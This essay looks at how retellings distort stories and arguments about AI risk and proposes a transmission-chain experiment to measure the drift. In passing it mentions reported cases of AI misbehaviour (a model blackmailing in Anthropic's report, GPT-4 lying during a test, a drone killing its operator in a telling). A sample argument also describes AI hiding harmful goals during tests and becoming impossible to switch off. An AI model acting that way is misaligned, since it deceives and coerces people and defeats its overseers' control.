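A machine with a mind may also be memorable because it breaks an expectation. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer argues that such ideas spread well because they are easy to remember and because people can explain the odd object with familiar notions such as belief and desire. Broken expectations also helped recall the most in the experiment with invented creation stories. But talking machines are now ordinary, so if the awakening-machine story appealed to people because it was surprising, it should be losing some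 of its appeal.

People's preference for passing on threats, which Blaine and Boyer found with product descriptions, could explain the story of the malevolent machine, but it explains the story of the awakening machine less well. The most quoted wishes in LaMDA's responses were for recognition and kindness, and the interview included a fable in which LaMDA was a wise owl who protected the other animals.

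Both plots come from fiction. In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works and sorted the hopes and fears in them into four pairs. One pair is the hope that AI will give people power over others and the fear that it will rise up against them. A reader who knows that plot can use it to fill the gaps in a short news report, much as Bartlett's subjects filled the gaps in his stories. Frankenstein, Skynet and Johnny 5 all appeared in the cases above, which is some evidence that fiction influences the retellings. But a journalist may add Skynet to a story that is already frightening, in which case the film didn't shape the story.

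Comparing cultures could help separate these explanations. A general human habit of detecting agents should produce the same stories everywhere, while the influence of fiction should vary with what people have read and watched. Freire and his co-authors describe an experiment by Spatola and colleagues, in which people saw examples of humans interacting with robots and rated different interpretations of the scenes. East Asian participants who believed more strongly in spirits or souls in objects attributed more thought to the robots, but not more emotion. Western participants with stronger beliefs of this kind attributed more emotion, but not more thought. This is evidence that culture influences what kind of mind people see in a machine, but the participants didn't retell anything. The spread of the Facebook story to India doesn't help much either, because the newspapers there copied an agency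 report that came from American websites.

None of these studies passed AI news down a chain, so the explanations remain borrowed from research on other material.

### How strong is the case for attraction?

Famous cases are a biased sample. Suppose that out of 1,000 reports about AI, 20 drift toward a frightening story and another 20 toward a dull or reassuring one, and that people remember ten of the frightening stories but only one of the others. Anybody who collected well-known examples would conclude that retellings nearly always become more frightening, although drift was equally common in both directions.

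*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a broader sample of 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models and health, published between December 2022 and December 2024. The tone was generally positive and became more so over time. The risks mentioned were mostly about unreliable information. These were separate items rather than successive versions of one message, and health may attract more hopeful stories than other subjects. Still, although the GPT-4 and drone stories both spread during those two years, discussion of AI in health evidently didn't turn into stories about rebellious machines.

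Media incentives could produce much of the pattern even if readers had no tendency to produce it themselves. An editor who needs clicks will put the shutdown in the headline and leave the explanation for the article, as the *Independent* did. The Register also blamed the companies. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, told the website that corporate laboratories promoted their work more aggressively than most scientists would once have found acceptable. Facebook's phrase about the bots' own language and Hamilton's conference talk both fit this complaint, because in each case the most exciting version came from inside the organization.

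The incentive to attract clicks can't easily explain every case. A personal blog and an academic paper also credited GPT-4 with more agency than the test had shown, though their writers had little to gain from clicks. They may have absorbed the journalists' version first. The argument in *The Start Button Problem* also needed an example of an AI system acting as an agent, which is another motive.

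The best evidence for attraction would be stories that began with little in common and repeatedly became alike as they were retold, but these five cases provide little of it. Hamilton's drone killed its operator in the first telling, Claude's blackmail was in Anthropic's own report, and LaMDA declared itself a person in the first document. GPT-4's lie was also in the original account, and retellers mainly removed the people who had helped. Only the Facebook story began as something very different, a technical remark about keeping a bot's English readable, and it changed during a public quarrel about whether AI would destroy civilization. The evidence would be stronger if reports about weather forecasting or protein structures, which contain no talking machine and no conflict, also acquired a machine with its own plans when retold.

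## Are arguments about AI risk exaggerated or softened as they spread?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people pass an argument about AI risk down a chain. The closest experiments covered other subjects, such as triclosan, nuclear power and, in chains of language models, artificial sweeteners. The best evidence so far is what different groups believe about AI, a handful of documented retellings, and studies of people who read or talk about the risk without passing anything on.

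### What tellers already believe

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Our World in Data reports that 73 percent of respondents in a Quinnipiac poll the month before were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

A person can be very concerned about extinction while giving it a 2 percent chance. In June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi questioned 4,800 Americans, who rated existential risks from AI as less likely than immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses, but about equal in impact.

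The AI Impacts median estimates of 5 or 10 percent for outcomes as bad as human extinction are close to the 5 percent that Hoes and Gilardi cite from a survey published in 2018. The typical AI researcher's answer therefore seems to have changed little between that earlier survey and 2023.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people who have done very well in forecasting contests) how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3 percent among the experts and about 0.4 percent among the superforecasters. AI has since advanced faster than most of them expected, so their answers might be different now. We can still use the gap to work out a prediction, because both groups answered the same question.

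Suppose each group retells an argument that puts the chance at 1 percent. If the changes come mainly from tellers' prior beliefs, each teller might shrink the gap between the figure they hear and their own estimate to 45 percent of its size, as in the earlier examples. If the changes come mainly from alarm, each teller might raise the figure by a quarter, whatever they believe.

| Retellings | Priors rule, AI experts | Priors rule, superforecasters | Alarm rules, either group |
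|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

Both explanations predict that the experts will strengthen the argument, but they predict opposite changes among the superforecasters. The rates are illustrative. Tellers who repeat "1 percent" unchanged would produce neither pattern.

Dates could drift toward retellers' prior beliefs in the same way. In a Forecasting Research Institute report from June 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2047, assuming that it happens this century. If prior beliefs determine how the message changes, superforecasters who retell an argument that such AI will arrive by 2030 should make the date later.

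It is harder to predict how the general public would change a message. People who worry about AI but think job losses are more likely than extinction might keep a message about extinction alarming but make it about job losses instead.

### Forecasts retold as prophecies

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median date for this rapid progress to 2028. The team kept the story in 2027 partly because he still thought 2027 was the single most likely year. The scenario has two endings. In one, AI could move against humanity as early as 2030, and in the other, people keep control but a small elite holds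 most of the power.

Some news outlets later turned this forecast of the likeliest year for a technical milestone into a firm date for the end of the world. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists several examples from coverage of the group's revised forecasts. A headline in *Inc* claimed that an expert had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027, and the *Daily Mirror* offered to reveal "exactly how long is left". In April 2025, Eli Lifland, another member of the team, had thought human-level AI was as likely to arrive after 2031 as before it.

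The same mistake made the forecasters seem to have pushed back their predictions more than they had. According to the project, the *Washington Post* compared Kokotajlo's old most likely year, 2027, with his new median of about 2030. His old median was 2028, so the comparison overstated the change by about a year. A reader who saw both kinds of story could wrongly conclude that Kokotajlo had made a confident prediction of doom and that it had failed.

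Axios' *First look* (2026) changed the message of *AI 2027* less. The article was about the group's new proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, and it described *AI 2027* as a report "predicting dire outcomes". That description leaves out the uncertainty and the ending in which people survive, but it adds no made-up date.

Critics of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, have also removed conditions from its argument. The book's thesis, as quoted in Lawfare, is that everyone will die if anybody builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, describes this as a belief that research "will inevitably produce superintelligent machines" and that those machines will inevitably kill everyone. The first "inevitably" can't be right,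 because the review's own subtitle criticizes the book's call to outlaw such research, and a ban would be pointless if nothing could prevent superintelligence.

El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) adds a deadline to the book's thesis, which contains no date. The abstract says both *AI 2027* and the book claim that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. A table later in the article is closer to the thesis. It describes the book as claiming that any superhuman AI will kill humanity, which restores the "if" but still omits the qualification about current techniques.

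Both writers reject the argument they retell, yet they make it more extreme, perhaps because an extreme claim is easier to dismiss. If tellers simply moved claims toward their own beliefs, these two would have softened it. A skeptical retelling can therefore exaggerate what the other side believes and still leave readers less worried about AI. Neither of the simple predictions in the table allows for this, since both treat reporting a claim as the same as endorsing it.

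The original argument can also be hard to identify. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument and no single text for critics to answer. "AI will kill everyone" greatly exaggerates Carlsmith's argument, but as a summary of Yudkowsky and Soares, it mainly leaves out their conditions. Someone who has heard only Yudkowsky and Soares's version and repeats it is not distorting Carlsmith's.

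### Loss of control retold as unemployment

At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a statement by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. According to *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of "the effect on jobs", which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman discussed employment without correcting him. Raw Story's *OpenAI CEO reveals his biggest fear to Senate panel* reports that another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, later told the senators that he didn't think jobs were Altman's worst fear.

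Blumenthal repeated the quotation but changed its meaning, so a count of surviving words would have shown no loss. The change fits the idea that people who retell a message pull it toward what they already believe, because Blumenthal replaced Altman's fear with one of his own. The case also shows that a source who is in the room may let a mistake pass, and that somebody else may correct it.

Researchers sometimes soften the risk when they summarize their own work. Hoes and Gilardi's paper discusses existential and catastrophic risks, but Hoes called them "sci-fi doom" in a social media post reproduced in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. The phrase is short and memorable, but it implies that the risks are imaginary, and the experiments didn't test whether they are.

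Some campaigners want to shift the message away from extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction fail to mobilize people. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have trouble engaging with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize, while existential risk came last in every demographic group.

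They also point out that few people searched online for "AI extinction" even after the widely reported statement of May 2023, in which leading AI scientists and executives said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But searches are a poor measure of concern, and the Quinnipiac result suggests that many people worry about the danger without looking it up. The message test is better evidence, but the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group, ran it to choose messages for a campaign. The foundation didn't examine which messages people would repeat, or whether people who responded to a message about jobs would go on to support measures against loss of control.

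### Studies of readers and speakers

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give some idea of how much a single exposure to headlines about AI risk changes people's views. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*. In two of the three experiments, headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such outcomes by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points and was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

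If readers keep most of their earlier opinion, it could easily affect what they say next. But nobody in these experiments passed the headlines on, and people can accurately report a claim they don't believe. The headlines were also all written in the same sober style, so the experiments don't show what effect a headline like the one in *Inc* would have.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied arguments before any retelling. They used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, and two people checked the results for 30 speakers. A typical chain of reasoning had five premises. Speakers left at least one premise unstated for 76 percent of the conclusions, although podcast guests have far more time to explain themselves than most people do.

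When a speaker leaves a premise unstated, listeners have to fill it in from what they already believe, so an argument can change even if they remember every word. Speakers stated 91 percent of their factual premises but left about a third of their causal ones implicit. Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mostly over causes and forecasts, and hardly at all over current facts. A retelling could therefore keep every stated fact and still lose what the two sides disagree about.

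Pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones, so they should be slightly more likely to lose a premise when retold. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of surviving a retelling, as assumed earlier, all the premises would survive one retelling about 27 percent of the time for a pessimistic conclusion and 30 percent for an optimistic one. That difference is probably too small to make one side's arguments spread much worse than the other's.

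In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analyzed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals to find the frames, or ready-made interpretations, that people use to understand AI. People differed over whether developers design AI's abilities or the abilities emerge from large-scale training, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down. The researchers warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people fall back on such frames.

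Carlsmith's argument could be distorted in this way. A listener who sees AI as a tool may take "AI will seek power" to mean that powerful people will misuse it, and one who sees it as a mind may imagine an AI that resents its makers, but Carlsmith argues neither. The study identifies frames that people might use when they retell an argument, but it doesn't follow any message from one person to the next, so it can't show how often this happens.

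A count of topics also cannot show whether arguments about AI risk are exaggerated or softened as they spread. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) examined two Reddit communities about the harms of AI. About 12 percent of the posts it categorized fell under alignment and existential risk, fewer than under addiction and dependency. One of the two communities exists to discuss chatbot addiction, so the figure reflects the choice of communities as much as what people worry about.

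### Should people spread short versions?

Writers in effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, discussed this problem before most of these studies appeared. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) compared it to the game of Telephone. Fidelity means how accurately a way of communicating preserves an idea. It depends on how many ideas people can cover, how deeply they can cover them, how much feedback they get, and whether the setting leaves them willing to change their minds. A long private conversation does well on all four, unlike a political quarrel on Twitter, which fails them all.

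Vaughan's main example is "earning to give", the idea that some people can do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their income. Philosophers had written about it at length, with many qualifications, but newspapers ran headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan was less worried about copying errors than about media that leave no room for the qualifications. The Centre for Effective Altruism, where Vaughan worked, became skeptical of mass media and preferred books, conferences and conversations.

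Arnold (2019), in *You Get About Five Words*, argued that the size of an audience limits how much one can convey to it. By his count, someone who talks to one colleague for three hours every workday can convey 4.3 million words in a year, but someone who wants to coordinate thousands of people can convey only about five. Arnold warned at the top of the post that the numbers were made up. Daniel Filan objected in a review that the number was still the easiest part to remember, because the title includes "about five" but not the warning.

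In *You get about how many words exactly*, a follow-up from February 2026, Arnold guessed that the limit comes from working memory, which holds roughly four to seven items. He expected "ML-based superintelligence would kill everyone" to shrink to "AI will kill us", then to "AI doom". Filan pointed out that one remembered item can contain much more than one word, and Arnold partly agreed. Neither cites a test of where the limit lies. The broader claim that brief messages lose qualifications has much better support, including the experiments in which a single retelling removed most of the information about a forecast's reliability.

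The case for restricting how an idea spreads also depends on the claim that a bad version does lasting damage. Vaughan suggested that crude publicity makes more people aware of an idea without making them like it, and so reduces the number who might eventually accept it. If that is true of AI risk, someone who first hears "AI will end humanity in 2027" may be harder to persuade with a careful argument in 2028.

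The case for short versions is that other people will produce them anyway. *Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*, an unfinished draft by an experienced social media campaigner, accepts that long formats should come first, but argues that staying off social media lets distorted versions take over there. Arnold adds that a few words can persuade people to read more. The nuclear power and food additive chains offer some indirect support for answering distortions, since tellers made far fewer errors when they saw the original articles again. But they had to read those articles, whereas social media users can scroll past a correction.

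An invented example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a long article reaches 1,000 people, of whom 60 percent understand the argument, and a slogan reaches 100,000, of whom 2 percent look the argument up and understand it. Then 2,000 people understand because of the slogan and 600 because of the article, but the slogan also leaves 98,000 people with a crude version. The slogan is better if the crude version does no harm, but if it makes even 2 percent of those 98,000 permanently unwilling to listen, the 1,960 people lost outnumber the extra 1,400 who understand.

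An experiment could measure that harm. In *Effective outreach*, rsturrock (2021) proposed a randomized trial in which people would read strong, weak or unrelated arguments and then rate how receptive they were to effective altruism, but reported no results. A similar trial for AI risk would also need to follow people long enough to see whether a bad first impression fades.

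## How could changes in AI risk arguments be measured?

In the triclosan and nuclear power chains, the message's content, the tellers' beliefs, the need to shorten the message and the retelling itself could all have contributed to the changes. An experiment on AI risk could separate these influences by giving an alarming and a reassuring argument to people who disagree about the danger, and by having other people summarize the original arguments directly.

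### Two arguments and two groups of tellers

The alarming argument might read:

> Maria Keller, a computer scientist, estimates a roughly 10 percent chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2050. Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at most tasks. Competition may lead them to release it before they finish testing it. Nobody can yet reliably check what goals an AI system has. A system with harmful goals might hide them during tests. By the time anyone noticed, it might be running too many vital services to switch off.

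The reassuring one might read:

> Maria Keller, a computer scientist, roughly estimates a 1 percent chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2050. AI may improve slowly enough for people to notice problems early. Companies lose customers when their systems misbehave, so they have reasons to test those systems. Engineers learn from small failures how to prevent larger ones. Other AI systems might help catch a dangerous one. If it still caused harm, its owners might switch it off before the damage spread too far.

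Each argument has 84 words, five premises, four hedges ("roughly", "may" and two uses of "might") and the same invented source. The arguments could still differ in difficulty, so other people should first rate how clear and convincing they are.

Researchers could also take premises from real debates. Koçak and colleagues, for example, extracted Yann LeCun's claim that AI breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. They also extracted Roman Yampolskiy's claim that guaranteeing permanent safety would mean keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. The seed should spell out any premise the speaker left implicit, since coders can't tell whether a teller lost something that was never stated.

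A few weeks before the experiment, researchers would ask a large group of people how likely they think AI is to cause a global catastrophe by 2050, mixing this question in with unrelated ones. They would then recruit tellers from the most and least worried thirds, and each chain would include only tellers from the same third. Unlike the triclosan study, this experiment could measure starting opinions directly, because most people have some opinion about AI.

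Researchers can't randomly assign these beliefs, so a difference between the groups might come from something else, such as education. They can randomly assign the argument and whether a person retells it or summarizes the original.

Each chain would have four tellers, who would cut the message in turn to about 70, 55, 40 and 30 words. For each chain, one more person from the same group would shorten the seed straight to 30 words as a direct-summary control. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues told their participants to convey the most important information as if informing another person, and disabled copying and pasting. They considered keeping the length constant but expected people to copy the text, and they worried that people asked to write from memory would take screenshots.

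Some participants will have a chatbot write their version. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran chains in which people and a language model planned, wrote and revised stories. They recorded typing, blocked pasting and asked participants whether they had used AI. They still dropped 40 of 467 stories, partly because one suspect contribution spoils every later version in its chain. Researchers should therefore recruit more tellers than they need.

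Finally, people who took no part in the chains would read an original message, a fourth teller's version or a direct summary, and then give their own estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. Each person should read only one message, because the first would affect their estimate after the second.

### The coding sheet

Suppose the third teller in one chain writes, "A computer scientist says AI will probably cause a catastrophe by 2050. Companies are racing to build it, and it might pretend to be safe. When people find out, they won't be able to switch it off." The completed sheet could look like this (the readers' estimates are invented).

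| Original | Retelling | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1: companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people | "Companies are racing to build it" | Partly kept |
| Premise 2: competition may lead them to release it before testing is finished | "racing" | Partly kept |
| Premise 3: nobody can reliably check a system's goals | Nothing | Lost |
| Premise 4: a system with harmful goals might hide them | "it might pretend to be safe" | Kept |
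| Premise 5: it might be running too many vital services to switch off | "they won't be able to switch it off" | Partly kept |
| Conclusion: AI might cause a global catastrophe by 2050 | "AI will probably cause a catastrophe by 2050" | Strengthened |
| Probability: 10 percent | "probably" | Number lost, probability raised |
| Hedges: four | One ("might") | Three fewer |
| Source: Maria Keller, a computer scientist | "A computer scientist" | Partly kept |
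| Readers' own estimate: 8 percent | 14 percent | Six points higher |

Researchers can code each premise as kept, partly kept, lost or contradicted, and the conclusion as unchanged, missing, stronger, weaker or reversed. If the original conclusion is "AI will probably cause a catastrophe", then "AI could cause some problems" weakens it and "AI won't cause a catastrophe" reverses it. To give "probably" a numerical value, researchers can ask another group what probability the sentence conveys.

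The word "racing" is hard to code because it suggests competition but doesn't mention unfinished tests. One coder might count the second premise as partly kept and another as lost. The codebook, which contains the instructions for coders, needs a rule for such cases before anyone sees the results.

### How many chains?

The independent unit is the chain rather than the teller. The number of chains needed in each condition for a simple comparison of two conditions is roughly

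n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the size of the difference, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance threshold, and the 0.84 from 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For a medium difference (d = 0.5), the formula gives 63 chains per condition, and a more exact calculation gives 64. Two arguments and two groups make four conditions, so the experiment needs 256 chains, with 1,024 tellers in total, and another 256 people to write the direct summaries.

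That may still be too few. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, suggests 0.4 as a first estimate of the smallest difference worth detecting in psychology. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 100 chains per condition. Testing whether a difference of 0.5 in the worried group disappears in the unworried group takes about 128 chains per condition, because the test compares two differences and each has its own random error.

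Adding chains is more informative than lengthening them. If messages from the same chain have a correlation of 0.5, the 256 messages in one condition contain about as much information as 102 independent ones (256 / (1 + 3 × 0.5)). A test that treats all 256 as independent will produce too many false positives.

A mixed model allows for this dependence and still uses every message. For the number of surviving premises, it could be

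premises = a + b × step + c × worried + g × step × worried + chain + seed + error

"Worried" is 1 for the worried group and 0 for the other. If b is −1 and g is 0.4, unworried chains lose one premise per retelling and worried chains lose 0.6. The "chain" term allows some chains to keep more premises than others for reasons the other terms don't capture, and a fuller model would also allow the rate of loss to vary from chain to chain.

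The "seed" term allows for differences between original messages. With only one alarming argument, an apparent effect of alarm might be an effect of those particular 84 words. The researchers could write eight arguments of each kind and start eight chains from each in both groups, which again makes 64 chains per condition. Both groups would retell the same arguments, so differences between seeds would largely cancel out when comparing the groups, but not when comparing alarming arguments with reassuring ones. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) points out that most power formulas don't cover experiments that sample both materials and people. Researchers can instead simulate the experiment many times and count how often it detects the difference.

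A small pilot is useful for testing the instructions and codebook, but not for estimating the size of an effect. In an example from Brysbaert, studies of about 20 people on whether old or young adults know more words produced results ranging from 1.5 standard deviations in favor of the young to 2.5 in favor of the old.

### Preregistration and claims of "no drift"

If researchers test ten independent outcomes at the 5 percent level and none has changed, they still have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one significant result (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>). Small samples can cause the opposite problem, missing real effects. Brysbaert describes a simulated experiment with three real, medium-sized effects but only ten people in each group. At least one effect was significant 71 percent of the time, but all three were significant only 4 percent of the time. Different laboratories running this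 experiment would therefore have reported different effects.

To limit this, researchers can preregister the study by publishing their hypotheses, exclusion rules, codebook and analysis plan before collecting data. They should also name one main outcome. The readers' own estimate seems the best choice, because it measures amplification most directly.

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that nothing changed, even if the study was preregistered. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers first decide the largest difference that would be too small to matter in practice. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a larger increase and one to rule out a larger decrease. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, advises setting the upper and lower limits in advance.

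Suppose the researchers decide that a change of less than 3 percentage points in readers' estimates doesn't matter. If the 90 percent confidence interval for the change runs from −1 to +2 points, they can claim that there was no important drift, because the whole interval is between −3 and +3. If it runs from −4 to +6, they can't claim that there was drift or that there wasn't. An interval from +0.5 to +2 would show a real change that is too small to matter.

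Showing that two conditions don't differ by much takes many chains. If there is truly no difference, ruling out a difference of 0.5 standard deviations takes about 70 chains per condition, and ruling out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 430.

### More realistic versions

Once the basic chain works, researchers can make it more realistic one feature at a time. For example, each teller could receive messages from two people in the previous step, while tellers in a control condition receive one person's message twice. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews an experiment with demonstrators that used this kind of control. Because the chains would share tellers, each linked group would count as one observation. With four steps and 64 groups, each condition would need 512 people, instead of the 256 needed with one teller per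 step.

The researchers could allow questions by letting neighboring tellers talk to each other and coding only what the better-informed speaker says, as Moussaïd and colleagues did when coding the tone of their messages. They could also give some tellers a link to the original argument. They should then compare everyone who received the link, whether or not they clicked on it, with everyone who didn't, because people who click are probably more careful to begin with.

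If participants can choose whether to share a message, some chains will stop. When one person declines, the researchers can offer the message to another and count the refusals. They would then have separate measures of how a message changes and how willing people are to repeat it.

A language model could also replace one teller, and the effect could depend heavily on its position. In the story experiment, Li and colleagues found that readers rated stories from chains made only of GPT-4 Turbo as more creative than those from all-human chains (5.10 against 4.35 out of seven), but the GPT-4 Turbo stories were much more alike. When a person did the planning, the stories differed more from one another, and they remained more varied through all the later AI steps. Having a person write the first draft had much less effect. By analogy, a model that summarizes a paper for the first human teller might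 make all the later versions more alike, while a model in the third position would have less opportunity to do so.

The model should receive the same neutral instructions as the human participants. Researchers should also ask it to guess the study's purpose, especially if the model is recent. In an early sample for *The PIMMUR Principles*, older models recognized about 51 percent of published simulations, and newer models recognized a higher percentage of the full set.

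### Following a paper into the world

An observational study could apply the same coding sheet to real retellings. Researchers would start with a random sample of papers, such as 50 papers on catastrophic AI risk from one year. For the next 12 months, they would collect every summary, news report, podcast transcript and public post they could find about each paper. They should keep papers that nobody mentions in the study, because looking only at famous cases would bias the results.

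Widely read retellings cause a similar problem. Suppose nine blog posts with 100 readers each repeat a paper's probability estimate, and one newspaper article with 10,000 readers leaves it out. Then 90 percent of the retellings include the estimate, but only about 8 percent of readers see it. The study should report both figures.

It is often hard to tell who copied whom. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a large trial published in 2006, which found that eating less fat and more fruit, vegetables and grains had little effect on certain diseases in women aged 50 to 79. News reports then claimed that food had little to do with health. A writer who repeated this claim might have misread the paper or read only the earlier reports.

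Publication dates can rule out some sources, since nobody can copy an article that doesn't exist yet, although researchers need archived copies in case somebody edited a page later. Links, credits, distinctive phrases and unusual mistakes are better evidence. If a paper gives a 10 percent probability, one website misprints it as 19 percent, and two podcasts repeat 19 percent, the podcasts probably got the figure from the website or from somebody who had read it. A common mistake, such as changing "catastrophe" to "extinction", is weaker evidence because several people could make it independently.

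Researchers can also ask the writers what they read. They could then label each connection as certain, probable or unknown, and check whether the results hold with only the certain ones. They will still miss most private conversations and chatbot summaries.

### Language models as coders

The basic experiment would produce 1,280 messages. Coding nine items in each would require 11,520 judgments, not counting the readers' estimates. A language model could make these judgments quickly, but researchers using this approach have found both encouraging and worrying results.

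For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models and three doctoral students code texts from 14 political science studies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the seven tasks where people agreed more, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven, people's alpha with one another was 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

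Models also disagreed with one another mostly about the texts that people disagreed about. For one task, a clearer codebook raised agreement between people from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models improved too. The rule for coding "racing" may therefore matter more than whether a person or a good model applies it.

However, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Model Hacking* that even the best of 18 older models led to wrong conclusions for about 31 percent of 2,361 hypotheses. A researcher could have produced a false positive for 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real effect by picking a convenient model and wording of the instructions. The two studies are compatible because a model can agree with people on most texts and still make errors that favor one condition. If a model detected the second premise more readily in alarming messages, for example,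 it could make the arguments appear to differ in a way the tellers didn't cause.

Two people should therefore code a random sample of perhaps 200 messages without knowing the teller's group, the message's position in the chain or the model's answers. Koçak and colleagues had two reviewers check 200 chains of reasoning that models had extracted, and neither had any reservations about 196 of them. This is reassuring, but people may accept an answer they are shown even when they would not have given it themselves.

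The researchers should compare the model's codes with the blind coders' codes separately in each condition, and preregister the model's version and instructions. They should also repeat the main test using only the human codes. When Baumann and colleagues used 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was around 10 percent, but a sample that small will miss many real differences.

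The sample needs extra examples of rare outcomes, such as reversed conclusions. If only a few messages contain one, coders can agree on nearly everything and still have a low alpha. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when some messages remain ambiguous. If 60 of 200 conclusions are clearly stronger and another 20 could be read either way, the share that became stronger is between 30 and 40 percent.

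### What would count against each hypothesis?

In the table, "equivalent" means that any difference falls within limits the researchers set in advance. A nonsignificant difference alone would not count against any of the hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Retelling makes arguments more alarming, whatever tellers believe | In unworried chains, readers of the last version give lower estimates than readers of direct summaries |
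| Tellers pull arguments toward their own beliefs | Last versions from worried and unworried chains lead to equivalent estimates |
| Different arguments converge as people retell them | Within each group, estimates for the two arguments stay as far apart as they are for direct summaries |
| Conclusions outlast premises | Premises survive as often as conclusions, or more often |
| Retelling does damage beyond that of shortening | Last versions and direct summaries are equivalent in accuracy and in readers' estimates |

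Some results would fit more than one hypothesis. If retelling raised readers' estimates by 8 points in chains of worried people and by 3 points in chains of unworried people, it could be making messages more alarming in general and, to a lesser extent, shifting them toward what the tellers already believe.
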